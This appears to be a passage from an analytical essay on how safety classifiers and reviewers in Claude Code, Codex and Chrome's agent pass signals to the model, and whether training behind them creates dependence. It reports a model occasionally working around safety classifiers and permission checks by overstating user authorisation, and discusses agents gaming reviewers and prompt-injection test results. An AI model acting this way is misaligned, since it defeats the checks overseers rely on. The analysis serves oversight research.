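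Claude Code's classifier also reviews work delegated to a subagent before the main agent reads the subagent's report. The report arrives with a security warning if the classifier flags a problem, or with a note to verify the work if the classifier is unavailable. The main agent can therefore distinguish an unchecked report from one that passed review, as in the earlier calculation with a separate "no verdict" code. Neither of Anthropic's posts on auto mode mentions a similar note for a probe that fails to run.

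### The change of default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Newer versions extend this default to interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic argued mainly that people had stopped reading permission requests, since they approved 97% of them.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

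The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, though testers with none of their own files at risk may have been less careful than they would be at work. The study compares the classifier only with a human reviewer. The agent did not propose the dangerous commands, so the results don't show how it behaves under either kind of review.

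Under the new default, sessions normally contain the filters' output. For a separate analysis, Anthropic used sessions from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. If developers trained a model on such sessions without removing the denials and warnings, the filters' output would become an undeclared input to its training. Anthropic does not say whether this happens.

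The filter also changes independently of the agent. The default classifier has moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and users of recent versions can choose a different model. Anthropic also gave the classifier more context after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. On a test set that Anthropic had never received, the updated classifier caught about half of the cases the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over all of Apollo's cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. An agent that had learned to leave the newly missed cases, or negative flips, to the classifier would be less safe on them after the update, even though the classifier had improved overall.

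### Reminders in Claude's chat app

When a classifier detects possible misuse, such as an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's chat app can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) calls this response steering.

Anthropic publishes its main system prompts, which show when it began telling Claude that classifiers can trigger reminders and warnings. An October 2025 copy of the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentions only a reminder for long conversations. The April 2026 prompt for Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six reminders and warnings, including "cyber_warning" and "ethics_reminder", and explains that Claude may receive one because a message "has triggered a classifier". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated November, has the same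 list and similar wording.

These prompts confirm that classifier-triggered text reaches the model, but for most reminders they give only the name, not the text. The software developer Simon Willison has also complained that the published prompts omit the text Anthropic adds for particular features.

A model trained with these reminders could come to rely on them instead of judging the request. The Opus 5 prompt states that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions and that users can falsely attribute text to Anthropic, so a forged permission should fail. However, a forged warning could still make Claude refuse a harmless request, and these instructions don't help when a genuine warning is missing.

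Another filter changes which queries a model answers. Claude Fable 5 and its successors are more capable than Opus 5, but safeguards redirect some of their queries on risky topics to Opus 5. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The Opus 5 prompt mentions that this can happen, but not whether a particular query was flagged. Fable never answers the redirected queries, so it would get no practice with them if Anthropic trained it only on its own traffic. Anthropic doesn't say that it trains Fable this way.

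*Building safeguards for Claude* also describes how the safeguards team can work with the training staff to update the reward models when its detection systems flag harmful outputs. People decide what to change, so the connection is looser than in Ball and Haupt's experiments, where the classifier's score was part of the reward. Even so, a harm that the detection systems consistently missed would be less likely to prompt a change.

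### OpenAI's Codex and Google's Chrome

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs most commands in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections they can use. The agent has to ask before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that answers these requests in place of the user. In the paper's example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

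When the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex denies an action, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale. The product's documentation, *Auto-review*, says the agent is also told not to seek the same outcome by a workaround, and to continue only with a "materially safer alternative" or ask the user. If the reviewer runs out of time, the agent is told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

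Unlike Anthropic's action classifier, this reviewer reads some of the agent's messages and tool results as well as its proposed action. Training the agent to finish tasks behind such a reviewer could therefore teach it to describe its actions in ways that win approval. Trębacz and colleagues recognise the related danger that an agent optimised to complete tasks has an incentive to treat the approval boundary as an obstacle. They monitor for attempts to game the reviewer but give no figures. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on the test set of actions that exceeded what users wanted.

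Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a similar loop for Google's browser agent. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, receives information about each proposed action but no unfiltered web content. It rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal and sends feedback to the planning model, which can return control to the user after repeated failures. The planning model could learn to propose actions with little checking and wait for the critic's corrections.

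Google's design also hides content from parts of the web unrelated to the task, such as an advertisement on a shopping page. A model trained only on pages filtered this way would have less chance to learn to ignore hostile text. Google began with a simpler version that did not separate the sites the agent may read from those it may act on. Google also trains Gemini on known attacks, which gives the model some experience with hostile text that does not depend on the filter.

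### What the companies disclose about training and testing

None of the posts about these products says whether developers trained the models with the filters' messages in their context. The table shows the closest disclosures.

| Signal | How it reaches the model | Training with the signal | Test without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's warnings and denials | Text in the agent's context; denials also block actions | Not stated | Prompt-injection test with safeguards off |
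| Claude's chat reminders | Text added when a classifier fires | Not stated | Only for the system prompt's safety instructions |
| Codex's denials | Text in the agent's context, plus a blocked action | Trained to obey policy; denials not mentioned | Prompt-injection test in Full Access mode |
| Chrome's critic feedback | Text in the planner's context, plus a blocked action | Trained on known attacks; feedback not mentioned | None reported |

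The two prompt-injection tests come from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It included ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, an average of 0.09% succeeded, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. In Codex, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access mode.

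The Claude result is good evidence that these models did not need the warnings to resist this set of attacks. But Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so newer attacks might reveal more reliance on the warnings. The test also doesn't cover actions in which an agent exceeds its instructions without any attack, which are mainly what Anthropic tuned its action classifier to catch.

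The Codex result shows that the product is safer with its reviewer on. As with Snake, showing that the model had learned to depend on the reviewer would require a control, here a similar model trained without the reviewer's feedback.

Developers had already published comparisons of models with and without safeguards. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.6 system card, reported that at least one of 200 prompt injection attempts on a system with a graphical interface would succeed 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the chat app's safety instructions than through the API without a system prompt. That comparison tested the effect of removing standing instructions, not the reminders that a classifier triggers.

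Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products that share weights but differ in their safeguards, and it identifies which product each evaluation used. Running both on the same tasks would show how much the extra safeguards change the outcome, but not whether training with filters affected the shared weights.

The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found this behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored inside the company, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. This is evidence that a deployed model can get past a filter on purpose, but it doesn't show that training behind a filter taught it to, because a capable model could work out how to get past a block from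 reading the denial.

Anthropic could run a perturbation test on Claude Code by removing the probe's warning while keeping the tool result the same, or by adding the warning to a harmless page. Outsiders can't easily do this because the probe runs on Anthropic's servers. But the code for Codex's Auto-review is open source, so outsiders could replace a denial's rationale with unrelated text, as Zhao and colleagues did with forecasts, and see whether the agent still found a safer alternative.
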